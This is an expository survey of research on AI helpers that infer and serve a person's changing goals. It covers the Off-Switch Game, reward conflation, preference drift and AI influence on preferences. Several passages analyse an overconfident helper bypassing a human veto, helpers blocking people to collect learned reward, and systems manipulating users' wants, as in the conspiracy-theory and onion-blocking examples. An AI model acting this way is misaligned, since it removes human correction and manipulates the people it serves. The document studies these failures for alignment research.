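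If θ is 0.49, a person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would then make 90 more, worth 45.9. Making one of each earns the person 0.02 less but leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint plan, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas an efficient demonstrator would do so only when θ is exactly one half.

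The researchers also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task, using 500 random rewards. A demonstrator maximising its own reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. In the paper's example, a demonstrator choosing its path to inform the robot visited both good areas. These teaching paths produced significantly better results on every measure. But the simulated demonstrator knew how the robot learned, and people seldom know this about a machine.

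### Waiting, asking and accepting a veto

A helper in this game can wait for evidence or ask for it. Suppose that asking the principal which door they want reduces the reward by 0.05 and always gets a correct answer. Asking and then opening that door is worth 0.95, which is better than handing over the key or acting on a belief of 0.88, but worse than acting on a belief of 0.98. A helper asks when the penalty for asking is below its remaining chance of error, so a sufficiently confident helper does not ask.

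*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this reasoning to conversation. The user's intent is hidden, and the reward arrives only when the exchange ends. Earlier work generally assumed that the exchange ends as soon as the assistant acts, but here either side may be able to end it. This affects the user's options. If the user can reply to a poor first attempt, the attempt works as a question and a mistake only wastes time. If the first action is final, as with the key, the assistant has to ask beforehand. The assistant also needs a model of how users respond. In the experiments, this is a language model prompted to play a user with a given intent.

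The same logic can lead a helper to accept a veto. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises the Off-Switch Game, in which a robot can have a reason to leave its off switch working if it is unsure what a person wants and treats their decision to switch it off as evidence. Suppose opening the right door is worth 1, opening the wrong one is worth −1, and a vetoed action is worth 0. If the helper is 80% confident that it has chosen the right door, acting at once has an expected value of 0.6, while allowing a veto that is always used correctly has an expected value of 0.8.

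People make mistakes, though. If the principal blocks a right action or allows a wrong one 5% of the time, allowing a veto is worth p − 0.05 and acting at once is worth 2p − 1. When p, the helper's belief that the action is right, exceeds 0.95, the helper does better by its own estimate to bypass the principal. The helper that wrongly believes 0.98 when the evidence supports 0.73 would do so, expecting 0.96 but getting 0.46, when allowing a veto would have brought 0.68. The helper defers only while it is uncertain enough, and a wrong model of the principal's behaviour can make it too confident too soon.

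### Treating an action as a message

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac offer a way for people to correct a helper that starts with the wrong belief. In their block-building task, shape A works only with a block at the side, while shape B works with either placement. A helper that initially favours B and assumes people build as if they were alone may see a block at the side and still finish B, as in the earlier example.

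Their solution adds one round of reasoning. They first model a person who anticipates this literal helper and chooses blocks for their effect on it, then build a pragmatic helper that interprets each block as that person's choice. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. The modelled literal helper makes occasional mistakes, with a Boltzmann coefficient of 1. The values to the person are as follows:

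| Person's goal | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Shape A | 0.92 | −0.24 |
| Shape B | 1.08 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants B does better to put the block on top, because the literal helper will then be certain that they want B. A block at the side is therefore evidence that the person wants A. As the person's rationality grows without limit, the probability that the pragmatic helper assigns to A after seeing a block at the side approaches 1, whatever it believed at first.

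The paper proves that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible joint policy if every goal has its own signalling action and using the signal leaves the person no worse off. An algorithm checks both conditions in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by each player's number of actions. The paper calls the resulting helper maximally empowering, since the person can convey and achieve any goal.

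The guarantee holds only in the limit of perfect rationality. If the helper initially assigns a probability of 0.01 to shape A, the advantage of putting the block on top shrinks to 0.017 for a person who wants B. If the person's Boltzmann coefficient is 10, putting the block at the side then raises the probability of A only to about 0.02, so the helper still builds the wrong shape for a person who wants A.

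The pragmatic helper also needs a person who really does signal. Suppose three people in ten want A, the helper's starting belief is right about this, and both helpers act without mistakes. The success rates are then:

| | Person builds as if alone | Person signals |
|---|---|---|
| Literal helper | 70% | 70% |
| Pragmatic helper | 65% | 100% |

People who want B and build as if alone put a block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic helper takes it as a request for A. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves more generally that when both players share a payoff, a literal robot with a teaching human does better than a robot that expects teaching from a human who isn't teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that pragmatic helpers respond more to people's actions whether or not the model is accurate, which gives people more control. In this example, anyone who knows which block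 to place can get either shape from the pragmatic helper, but that control is of little use to people who don't know they are steering it. The researchers tested the method only in simulation, so it is unknown how many people would signal in the right way.

### AssistanceZero

The examples so far have two or three actions and a few goals. The Minecraft task in *AssistanceZero* has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, each one a house that the helper cannot see. The building area measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can hold one of ten block types, including air. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

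Proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that learns by trial and error without predicting the environment, failed at this task. The simulated person took 203 building actions with the trained helper and 200 alone. The researchers think the reward was too noisy for the helper to learn both the goal and how to act at once. Early in training, almost every block it placed was wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Rewarding the helper only for its own blocks made it slightly more active, but the researchers warn that this reward could be dangerous because the helper might prevent the person from acting so that it could act instead.

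AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. Its neural network produces four outputs: a policy for the helper, an estimate of future reward, a probability for each block type at every position in the finished house, and a prediction of the person's next action. A search procedure uses the last two outputs to simulate sequences of actions. Training then moves the policy towards the search results and corrects the predictions against what happened. With this helper, the simulated person needed 158 actions instead of 200, and the helper built 27% of the house.

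The helper learns about people from a simulated partner, so what it can learn is limited by how closely that partner behaves like a person. Partners trained only to earn reward built 96% or more of a house within five minutes, while real people built 42%. Partners trained to imitate recorded people predicted their actions well but worked too slowly, finishing about 71% in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for people. The researchers chose a partner that combines imitation with planning and finishes 91%. They trained it on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

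The resulting helper saved people actions, and those who built with it rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for a helper trained to imitate an expert assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants particularly liked how the helper learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the person broke a block, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

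This is good evidence that a helper can act on a belief over an enormous set of goals and revise it quickly. But guessing carries little risk in Minecraft, because a misplaced block loses the helper a point and takes one action to remove. The results don't show what happens when a mistake is permanent, or when the goal changes, since each participant built the same house throughout.

Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, limit the goals to a much smaller set, a fixed list of subtasks that either the person or the helper can complete. The helper uses the person's movements to update the probability that they are pursuing each subtask, and feeds these probabilities into its policy. If the person seems to be heading for one subtask, the helper can take another. When the person finishes a subtask, the helper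 discards the old evidence and forecasts the next subtask by simulation. The evidence for this method comes from numerical experiments.

### Narrowing the set of goals and serving it

Inference narrows the set of goals that a helper should serve, while keeping options open serves whatever set remains. A single formula can express both:

value of an action = Σ w(g) · C(g), summed over the possible goals g

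Here C(g) is the principal's chance of attaining goal g after the action, and w(g) is the weight on that goal. A helper that has learned nothing about the principal's goal weights all goals equally and tries to keep them all within reach, while one that is certain of the goal puts all the weight on it and takes the action that serves it best. When the helper is only partly certain, the weights are the probabilities it assigns to the goals, and the formula gives the principal's expected success before subtracting the action's cost.

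A helper can sometimes help before it has ruled out many of the principal's possible goals. In the Minecraft task, digging a foundation is useful for many different houses, but choosing the final decorations requires knowing the goal more specifically. The helper can start with the foundation and learn about the decorations in the meantime.

A designer can combine the two approaches by never letting the weights follow the belief all the way. With k possible goals and a belief b, one choice is

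w(g) = (1 − ε) · b(g) + ε/k

where ε is the probability that the belief is worthless. With two doors, ε = 0.2 and a belief of 0.98, the weight on the top door is 0.88, so the helper hands over the key. If the 0.98 was right, this caution costs the principal 0.08. If the evidence really supported 0.73, it gains them 0.17. It would not help with a goal missing from the list, such as the hatch in the floor.

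The order of the steps matters because a helper that first discards every goal with a probability below 5%, and then keeps the remaining ones open, would rule out the bottom door after the principal takes two steps up. Inferring goals and keeping them open can also help each other. A principal without a key may have no reason to walk to either door, so watching them teaches the helper nothing. Once they have the key, they go where they want, and the helper learns something for the next time.

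Few experiments compare the approaches fairly. Franzmeyer and colleagues, in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, left out inverse reinforcement learning because it needs expert demonstrations, which they did not assume were available. They also could not generate any, even with perfect knowledge of the environment, because the principal's best behaviour depends on the helper's policy, which they were trying to find.

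The difficulty in the room is that expert behaviour depends on the helper. If the helper hands over the key, an expert principal takes it and walks to a door. If the helper opens whichever door the principal points to, an expert stands still and points. Until someone chooses a helper, neither behaviour is the expert one. With no helper, the doors stay locked and the principal has nothing to demonstrate.

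This is a good reason not to use the standard method unchanged, but it does not rule out inference. Researchers could record the principal in a room with unlocked doors, or train the helper against a simulated partner, as AssistanceZero does. The comparison in the Overcooked kitchens included only a weak helper that inferred rewards. Franzmeyer and colleagues' results therefore show that increasing the principal's choice can work without inference, but not whether a good inference method would have done better.

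### Mistaking means for ends

Even an observer who sees plenty of expert behaviour can misunderstand the reasons for it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

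The paper describes a learned reward r̂ as conflating means and ends when, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − m) · r + m · V*

Here r is the true reward of a state, V* is the state's value, which includes everything a person expects to follow from it, and m is the degree to which the two are conflated, above 0 and at most 1. Because of this conflation, a state that is only a step towards something good receives reward of its own.

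An example with three states shows how much damage this conflation can do. Suppose an agent spends an average of 100 steps in a starting state with reward 0, then one step in an intermediate state with reward −1 and one step at a goal with reward 20, before returning to the start. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward for the intermediate state is 1 instead of −1, stopping there appears to earn 1 per step, while completing the cycle appears to earn only about 0.21. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays in the intermediate state, and the person gets −1 per step, the worst possible result. The paper proves that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has this effect once the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach.

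Ordinary training can produce the error. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and a reward is fitted on the assumption that they judge each clip by the sum of its rewards. But people also consider where a clip leads. If each clip is a single step, and people judge it by its reward plus the value of the state it ends in, the method learns the value function instead of the reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to fetch a key, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there.

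The potentials described earlier do not cause this problem as long as the transitions stay the same. With them, the agent gains reward for reaching a promising state but is penalized for leaving it and, if the state's potential is positive, for waiting there. A reward given for value as an end in itself carries no such penalty, so the agent can keep collecting it.

According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is sensitive to the mistake when its rewarding states are hard to revisit and it has promising but unrewarding states where an agent can stay. The room with one key meets both conditions. A helper that sees people hold the key just before they get what they want may learn that holding it is worth 0.9 per step. With a discount factor of 0.95, a principal who holds the key forever is then worth 18 to the helper, while one who goes through a door is worth 1. By this estimate, the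 helper would do best to keep both doors blocked. The room is only an analogy, because the proofs that the mistake leads to the worst possible result cover only the three-state world, and the researchers expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems.

The same objection applies to option-keeping, where the designer makes the mistake deliberately by using choice or empowerment to reward the helper at every step for the principal's means, whether or not the principal ever uses them. The copilot that hovered without landing had the same fault as the agent on the ladder. When inferring a reward, designers may be able to correct the mistake by modelling people as judging a situation partly by what they expect to follow from it, then subtracting that expectation. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating the expectation from the reward perfectly may be too difficult,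 and in their example a small error makes the agent stop short of the goal.

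## When the principal's wants change on their own

A helper that watches the principal walk along the wall can reach a belief of 0.98 in two steps, but only if it assumes the goal does not move. Drift, which is change in the principal's reward that the helper does not cause, weakens this belief because old evidence becomes less reliable and the goal can move between the helper's decision and the principal's arrival.

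### Old evidence loses value

The effect on belief is easiest to follow in log odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the goal is behind the top door. L is 0 when the doors are equally likely and positive when the top door is more likely. As before, the principal is Boltzmann-rational with a coefficient of 2, and a step towards the door they want is worth 1 more than a step away from it. A principal who wants the top door is therefore e² times as likely to step up as one who wants the bottom door, so an upward step adds 2 to L and a downward step subtracts 2.

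Suppose the wall is long and the principal takes ten steps up. A helper that assumes a fixed goal and first considered both doors equally likely now has L = 20, so it gives the bottom door a chance of about two in a billion. If the principal changes their mind and turns round, ten steps down only bring L back to 0. The helper needs to see an eleventh before it considers the bottom door more likely.

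Another helper allows a 2% chance at each step that the goal has switched doors. Before it uses a new step as evidence, it adjusts its old belief:

p becomes 0.98p + 0.02(1 − p)

*Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* derives this kind of update for an observer deciding which of two sources is producing noisy data. The rule is optimal when the probability of a switch, called the hazard rate H, is the same at every step. In log odds, as *Dissociable encoding of evolving beliefs and momentary belief updates* writes it out, the adjusted belief is

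ψ(L) = L + ln((1 − H)/H + e^(−L)) − ln((1 − H)/H + e^L)

The helper then adds 2 for an upward step or subtracts 2 for a downward one. With H = 0.02, (1 − H)/H is 49, so ψ cannot exceed ln 49, or about 3.89. The helper is therefore never more than 98% sure where the goal is before it sees the next step, however long the principal has walked upwards.

| Principal's steps | Fixed goal: L | Belief in top door | 2% switching: L | Belief in top door |
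|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten up | 20 | almost 1 | 5.75 | 0.997 |
| Then one down | 18 | almost 1 | 1.75 | 0.85 |
| Then a second down | 16 | almost 1 | −0.36 | 0.41 |
| Eleven down in all | −2 | 0.12 | −5.75 | 0.003 |

The second helper switches its best guess about the goal after two downward steps instead of eleven, and it loses very little certainty while the principal is still walking upwards. But it needs a roughly correct estimate of how often goals switch. It would need four downward steps at a hazard rate of 0.1% and only one at 20%. When the coefficient is 2, the principal steps the wrong way 12% of the time even if their goal has not changed, so a helper that assumed 20% switching would often mistake a slip for a change of goal.

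### Commitments and delay

Drift also affects what a helper should do with a belief that is correct when it acts. One step of 2% switching moves p towards one half:

0.98p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.96(p − 0.5)

Each further step multiplies the distance from one half by 0.96 again. If the helper's belief in the top door is 0.95 and the principal is ten steps away, the probability that the top door is the right one on arrival is

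0.5 + 0.96¹⁰ × (0.95 − 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.665 × 0.45 ≈ 0.80

Opening the top door now is therefore worth 0.80. Delivering the key is worth 1 − c if the principal follows the goal and opens the right door, so delivering it is better than opening the top door for any penalty c below 0.20. With a fixed goal, the limit was 0.05.

The result has the same form as the cautious weights (1 − ε)b + ε/k from the discussion of inference, with ε = 0.34 and k = 2. The hazard rate and the delay now determine ε, which the designer previously had to guess. A helper that acts just before the principal arrives therefore needs much less caution than one that acts early.

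Asking early also becomes less useful. Suppose asking carries a penalty of 0.05, and the principal answers correctly and then walks ten steps. The answer is still right on arrival with probability 0.83, so asking and then opening that door is worth 0.78. Acting on the belief of 0.95 without asking is worth slightly more, 0.80, and delivering the key, with a penalty of 0.1, is worth 0.90.

A helper that can stay by the wall could instead hold the key, watch where the principal goes, and open the door when they are one step away. The case for delivery is strongest when the helper has to commit early, perhaps because it has other work to do. But holding the key leaves the principal dependent on the helper until the last moment.

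### Inferring a reward that changes

These calculations give the helper the two possible goals and the hazard rate in advance. Researchers studying animals have had to learn the goals and the changes together. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describe an animal's reward with a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a number to every place in the environment. The reward at time t is a weighted sum of the maps:

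rₜ(s) = Σₖ αₖ,ₜ · uₖ(s)

Here uₖ(s) is the value of place s on map k, and αₖ,ₜ is the weight on that map at time t. Each weight equals its previous value plus a small random change, so the method favours explanations in which motives shift gradually. For a maze with 127 places and a trip of 20 steps, two maps and their weights take 294 numbers, whereas a separate reward for every place and step would take 2,540.

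The method starts with random maps and weights. It computes how a Boltzmann-rational animal would behave, adjusts the maps to make the recorded choices more likely, does the same for the weights, and repeats until the values settle.

The data came from mice that moved freely through a dark maze for seven hours. Ashwood and colleagues selected 200 similar trips by thirsty mice, fitted the model to 160 and tested its predictions on the other 40. The fitted model had one map with a high value at the water port and another with a high value at the entrance, which the researchers called home. The water map dominated at first, and home became more rewarding after about six seconds. For mice that had free access to water outside the maze and no port inside it, the fitted model had a home map and an exploration map. In both groups, the model predicted the held-out trips much better than methods that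 assume a fixed reward.

This is good evidence that a changing reward describes the mice better, but the method would be hard to use in a helper. It needs more than a hundred trips, and the researchers acknowledge that a single decision may reveal nothing about the current goal. It also assigns the weights by time since the start of a trip, so it describes how a typical trip unfolds and would not fit a principal who changed their mind at an unusual moment.

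The behaviour model also makes the simplifying assumption that the animal always plans as though its present reward will last. A principal who wants the top door now but expects to want the bottom one by the time they arrive might already be walking down. The model would then wrongly infer that they want the bottom door now.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) replaces gradual change with sudden switches between separate rewards, and these switches depend only on the current goal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025), Ke, Wu and colleagues make the switches depend on the animal's location too, and make the reward depend on where the animal has just been. Recent history matters in the labyrinth because the port gives water at most once every 90 seconds. Their method worked with trajectories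 of 500 steps, whereas earlier work on the same mice used similar trips of about 20 steps. It identified water, home and exploration as three separate goals. When the goal was exploration, it estimated that a mouse at the port valued leaving at 1.0 and staying at 0.4.

Some of this apparent drift may come from facts missing from the state. If the state recorded the mouse's thirst and the time since its last drink, one fixed reward might explain why it drinks, leaves and later returns. A helper that could observe those facts would have less change to predict. Behaviour can also change because a person is learning. A principal who turns back from the top door may have discovered that it is stuck, and still want the same thing as before. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling imperfect people assumed a fixed policy.

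Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small neural network to summarise the whole history and estimate the probability of each goal. The method then combines this estimate with the latest action. Suppose the history gives a probability of 0.6 that an agent is still pursuing its goal and 0.4 that it has given up. If its next action has a probability of 0.1 under the first explanation and 0.8 under the second, the probability that it has given up rises to

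(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.84

One test used simulated agents that grew more frustrated with each barrier they met. They had a 15% chance of giving up after one barrier and a 45% chance after three, up to a maximum of 90%. If a helper had put the barriers there, the change would count as influence instead of drift. The new method predicted the agents' behaviour best, though the version with memoryless switches came close. On the mouse data, the new method's log-likelihood for unseen trajectories was −0.65, against −0.73 for the method of Ke and colleagues (closer to zero is better). The new method also divided recordings of a person operating a robot arm into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling, without anyone labelling those phases.

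Sheng and colleagues worked with complete recordings, so their results don't show how quickly a helper could detect a switch as it happens. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses an algorithm that updates its estimate as data arrive, while the reward jumps between values at unknown times. The algorithm uses a constant step size instead of a shrinking one, so new data continue to affect its estimate. In a simple running average with a step size of 0.1, an observation made ten steps ago has about a third of the weight of a new one.

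Allowing the reward to change also makes it harder to identify. If the goal could change freely at every step, a new goal for each step would explain any path, including ten steps up and two down. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning can then arise at every time step, and reduces it by preferring explanations with few switches or with features that the different rewards share. The 2% hazard rate in the room has a similar effect, because it allows a change of mind but requires some evidence for it.

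### Guarantees for changing preferences

In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the assistant does not need a hazard rate or any other model of drift. The benchmark for assistance regret is the best pair of fixed rules, which respond to the principal's current preference. Suppose the doors lock again and the goal changes sides in each of 100 rounds. The pair "knock high for top, low for bottom" and "open the door the knock indicates" succeeds in every round, whereas always opening the same door succeeds in 50. Changing preferences therefore do not reduce success once the two players share a code.

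Without prior coordination, regret over T rounds, measured against 63% of the best pair's reward, grows roughly as T^(3/4). Halving the average shortfall per round therefore takes about sixteen times as many rounds, so learning a code this way could take longer than most people would tolerate.

This guarantee covers only changes that happen between decisions, because the assistant responds in the same round. In the room, the goal can move after the helper has opened a door, and a code agreed in advance would not help with that. The researchers suggest longer interactions as one extension of their work, even for a fixed preference.

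To show why preferences must be fixed before play, the paper considers an opponent who chooses each new preference after seeing the players' past behavior. Suppose there are three doors but only two kinds of knock, and the players choose their actions independently in each round. For each knock, the assistant can open at most one door with probability above one half. Two knocks can therefore cover only two doors, so the opponent can always make the principal want a door that the assistant will open no more than half the time.

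Over 600 rounds, the players can expect at most 300 successes. In hindsight, they could have had at least 400 by giving up on the least common door and using one knock for each of the others. Their regret is at least 100, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds however they learn. With three doors, this argument does not rule out the weaker 63% target, since 63% of 400 is only about 253. It does rule out that target with five doors and four knocks, because the best rules then succeed at least 80% of the time, and 63% of that is just over the 50% that the opponent allows.

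Real principals do not choose their wants to defeat a helper, so this proof does not show that helping them is impossible. But the restriction also excludes some ordinary drift, because wants can depend on earlier rounds even if a helper did nothing to change them. For example, thirst depends on how much the mouse has already drunk, and frustration on how many barriers the agent has met.

### Training a helper with hidden goals

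In *Preserving Agency in Reinforcement Learning under Unknown, Evolving and Under-Represented Intentions*, the source of the room with two doors, researchers tried to train a helper for a principal whose goal was hidden and could change. Some goals were also more common than others. The motivating example was an online clothes shop, where customers' tastes change and a recommender may serve common tastes at the expense of rarer ones. In the gridworld, the goal's location represents what the principal values.

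The principal follows a fixed planning program. At each step it simulates many sequences of actions, takes the first action of the best one and plans again. It tries to reduce its distance from the goal, measured in squares across plus squares up or down, and plans as if the helper will not move. The helper can walk, turn, pick up the key, open a door or stay still. It receives a small colour picture of the grid with the goal removed. Some versions receive several recent pictures as a short history.

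The helper learned by proximal policy optimisation and received the same reward as the principal, losing points at every step for each square between the principal and the goal. Over a million training steps, it eventually learned to help, though more slowly and with longer episodes than a helper that could see the goal. The principal's movements may have made this fairly easy. A planner that ignores walls when it measures distance tends to stand at the wall, level with its goal, which shows the helper which door to open.

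To study rare goals, the researchers placed most goals in the top row and fewer in the bottom one. Ordinary training then favours the top door. To correct this, they replayed unusual starting positions more often. They identified these using principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which they vary most, and measured how badly the summary reproduced each goal's position. The probability of replaying a starting position grew exponentially with this error.

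Suppose goals are spread evenly over three columns and lie in two rows, two squares apart, with nine in ten in the top row. A summary that keeps only one direction keeps the horizontal one and replaces every goal's height with the average. The squared error is 0.04 for a top goal and 3.24 for a bottom goal, so each bottom goal is e^3.2, or about 25, times as likely to be replayed as each top goal. Bottom goals then make up 73% of the replayed positions. If the rows were eight squares apart, the summary would keep the vertical direction instead and reproduce both rows exactly. The method would then no longer favour the rare row, because it detects goals that fit the summary badly, and these are not always the rare ones.

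The researchers picked the best helper from each kind of training and ran ten episodes with mostly top goals and ten with mostly bottom goals.

| Training, with mostly top goals | Success with mostly top goals | Success with mostly bottom goals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| With rare goals replayed | 0.40 | 0.70 |

For these two helpers, the difference on bottom goals (none out of ten against seven out of ten) is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference on top goals (six against four) could easily be. Ten episodes with one chosen helper are also weak evidence of how reliably the training method works. The second helper did better on bottom goals than on top ones, which suggests that the replay may have exchanged one bias for another.

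Taken at face value, the table also shows why average success is a poor measure here. The ordinary helper would fail every time with principals from the group with mostly bottom goals, yet it would still have the higher average if that group made up less than about 22% of principals.

The researchers also trained a helper on the choice reward of Franzmeyer and colleagues, but it learned almost nothing, and its episodes ran close to the 1,000-step limit. They had expected it to do better and suspected a problem with their implementation, so the failure is only weak evidence against the choice reward.

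Their last experiment concerned drift in the principal's goal. They worried that a helper sure of the goal might enforce it, so they proposed moving the goal at random during training to keep the helper uncertain. To test this, they put the principal and its goal in a corridor. The principal sometimes wandered off by mistake, so they predicted that a helper trained with a fixed goal would block the corridor to keep the principal near the goal. They expected a helper trained with moving goals to leave the corridor open.

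The helper mostly stood still instead. The researchers blamed the penalty for distance and started testing a reward given only for reaching the goal, but did not finish. A principal already in the corridor could probably reach its goal alone, so the helper would have little to gain by moving. Because the helper with a fixed goal did not block the corridor, the comparison could not show whether moving the goal prevents blocking.

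The experiments recorded how often and how quickly the principal reached its goal, but they did not measure agency. A helper that guesses the right door can score as well on both measures as one that leaves the decision to the principal. The helper's pictures did not show the goal, but its reward at every step of training gave it information about how far the principal was from the goal. Training in simulation with known goals is reasonable if real principals resemble the simulated ones, but it doesn't show that a helper could learn from people whose reward nobody can measure.

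### A test of whether moving goals teach restraint

The calculation for commitments suggests that changing goals should make a helper more willing to leave decisions to the principal, if it has a way to do so. The 2023 helper could not hand over the key. A better experiment would let the helper hand over the key for a penalty of 0.1, open either door, or wait. It would watch the principal take ten steps, then act once and leave the room while the principal was still ten steps from the doors.

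Researchers could train three groups of helpers. For the first, the principal's goal stays fixed and the principal's coefficient is 2. For the second, the coefficient is still 2, but the goal switches with a probability of 2% per step. For the third, the goal stays fixed, but the coefficient is 1, so the principal makes more mistakes. The third group would let researchers separate the effect of drift from the effect of ordinary uncertainty.

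All three groups would then face a principal who has taken ten steps up. The first and third should open the top door, because ten consistent steps leave almost no doubt about a fixed goal. The second should deliver the key if it has learned that the goal drifts, because the top door has only a 0.83 probability of being the right one on arrival. Raising the penalty for delivery would test how much the second group has learned, since it should switch to opening the door once the penalty exceeds 0.17. If the third group also delivered the key, noisy behaviour alone would be enough to make helpers cautious.

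To measure agency separately from success, the researchers could remove the helper after it acts, restart the principal from the same position with each goal in turn, and count the goals the principal can reach. Delivering the key would score 2, opening a door 1, and waiting 0. The test should also include cases where delivery is impossible and the principal's goal is clear, because a helper that has only learned to stand still would do nothing even in those cases.

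Researchers could then run the corridor test in a setting where blocking the way increases the helper's reward. They would first confirm that helpers trained with fixed goals block the way, and only then compare them with helpers trained with moving goals. Distinguishing success rates of 0.6 and 0.4 with 80% reliability takes about 95 episodes per group rather than ten, and each group would need many separately trained helpers.

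## When the helper changes what the principal wants

A helper that can talk can also satisfy its principal by changing what the principal wants. Suppose the principal wants the bottom door opened and the helper is standing beside the top one. Opening the door the principal wants gives a reward of 1, walking to the bottom door has a penalty of 0.4, and talking the principal into wanting the top door has a penalty of 0.1. If the helper's reward depends on what the principal wants at the end, it earns 0.6 by walking and 0.9 by talking. If the reward depends on what the principal originally wanted, talking and then opening the top door earns −0.1.

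This is influence, not drift, and a learning algorithm can discover that it pays without anyone designing it to.

### Rewards that the system can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover such cases. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has five elements:

- S, the possible states of the environment
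- Θ, the set of reward parameters θ that the person could come to have
- A, the actions available to the AI system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability of the next state and the next θ together
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person with parameter θ gives to a step

The parameter θ covers anything in a person's mind that affects how they judge a step, including beliefs and moods, because reward-learning methods cannot reliably separate these from preferences. A person can also judge steps that happen while their θ is different. For example, someone sober can have a view about what should happen when they are drunk.

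The paper defines influence by comparison with how θ would change over time if the system did nothing. A policy influences the person if it makes any sequence of θ values more or less likely than it would be under inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person. The definition includes changes that are only by-products of pursuing something else.

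In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing turns him back. The original Bob scores each step of conspiracy theories at −100 and each step without them at 10. The converted Bob scores them at 100 and −100. Over two steps, the totals are as follows:

| What the system does | By Bob's original reward | By the converted Bob's reward | By the reward Bob has at each step |
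|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the theories twice | −200 | 200 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| Does nothing twice | 20 | −200 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

The designer has to choose a column, even if θ is part of the state and one reward function is used for everything. Carroll and colleagues point out that in that case the designer either adopts the last column without arguing for it or still has to decide which θ to use to evaluate each step.

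### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing, testing them on Bob's case and several others. In one of these, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will not pursue poetry unless his AI assistant motivates him, and once he is a poet he dislikes being one.

| Notion | Reward that scores each step | Converts Bob? | Pushes Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
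| Real-time | The one the person has at that step | Yes, given three steps or more | No |
| Final | The one the person has at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| Initial | The one the person has at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time | The present one, but the system may not alter how rewards change | No | No |
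| Myopic | The present one, counting only the next step | No | Yes |
| Privileged | One that the designer picks | Only if the designer picks the converted Bob's | Only if the designer picks the ambitious Derek's |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each compared with inaction | No | No |

Real-time and final reward allow the most unwanted influence. Training a recommender system on clicks is close to using real-time reward, since users click according to their tastes at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished replies resembles using final reward, because a reply can affect the judgement of the person rating it.

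A helper can change what a person wants through its actions alone. In a version of the Overcooked kitchen that Carroll and colleagues describe, the person enjoys putting onions in pots with weight θ and delivering soup with weight 1 − θ. Each dish takes three onions and one delivery, so it brings 3 points of enjoyment to someone who likes only onions and 1 point to someone who likes only delivering. Doing a task makes the person like it more. Each onion moves θ halfway to 1, so two onions would move it from 0 to 0.75. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has an incentive to block the plates until someone who likes only delivering takes up onions.

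Using the initial reward can give the system a reason to prevent changes in what a person wants, although it seems to remove the incentive to cause them, since changing the person no longer changes the scoring. In the same kitchen, the robot now has a reason to keep the person away from the onions in case they come to like them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward, the system keeps him one, and if he recovers by chance, it reverses the recovery. Using the initial reward can even push people away from what they originally wanted, as with Derek, whose likes change when he achieves his ambition.

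The natural-shifts notion allows for change that would have happened anyway, so it need not hold people to their first opinions. Under it, the system still pushes Derek into poetry, because he would have kept that ambition without the system. The constrained notion prevents influence, but a tutor or therapist that may not change how its client's outlook develops can do little of its job. The privileged notion works if the designer knows which reward deserves authority, but deciding that is the original problem.

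Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a way of allowing some influence without deciding which reward is right. A policy π has to satisfy

expected total of R_θ under π ≥ expected total of R_θ under inaction, for every θ in Θ

"Unambiguous desirability" in the name refers to this condition. Among the policies that meet it, the system picks one for which no other such policy does better on one reward without doing worse on another. In Bob's case, inaction is the only policy that meets the condition.

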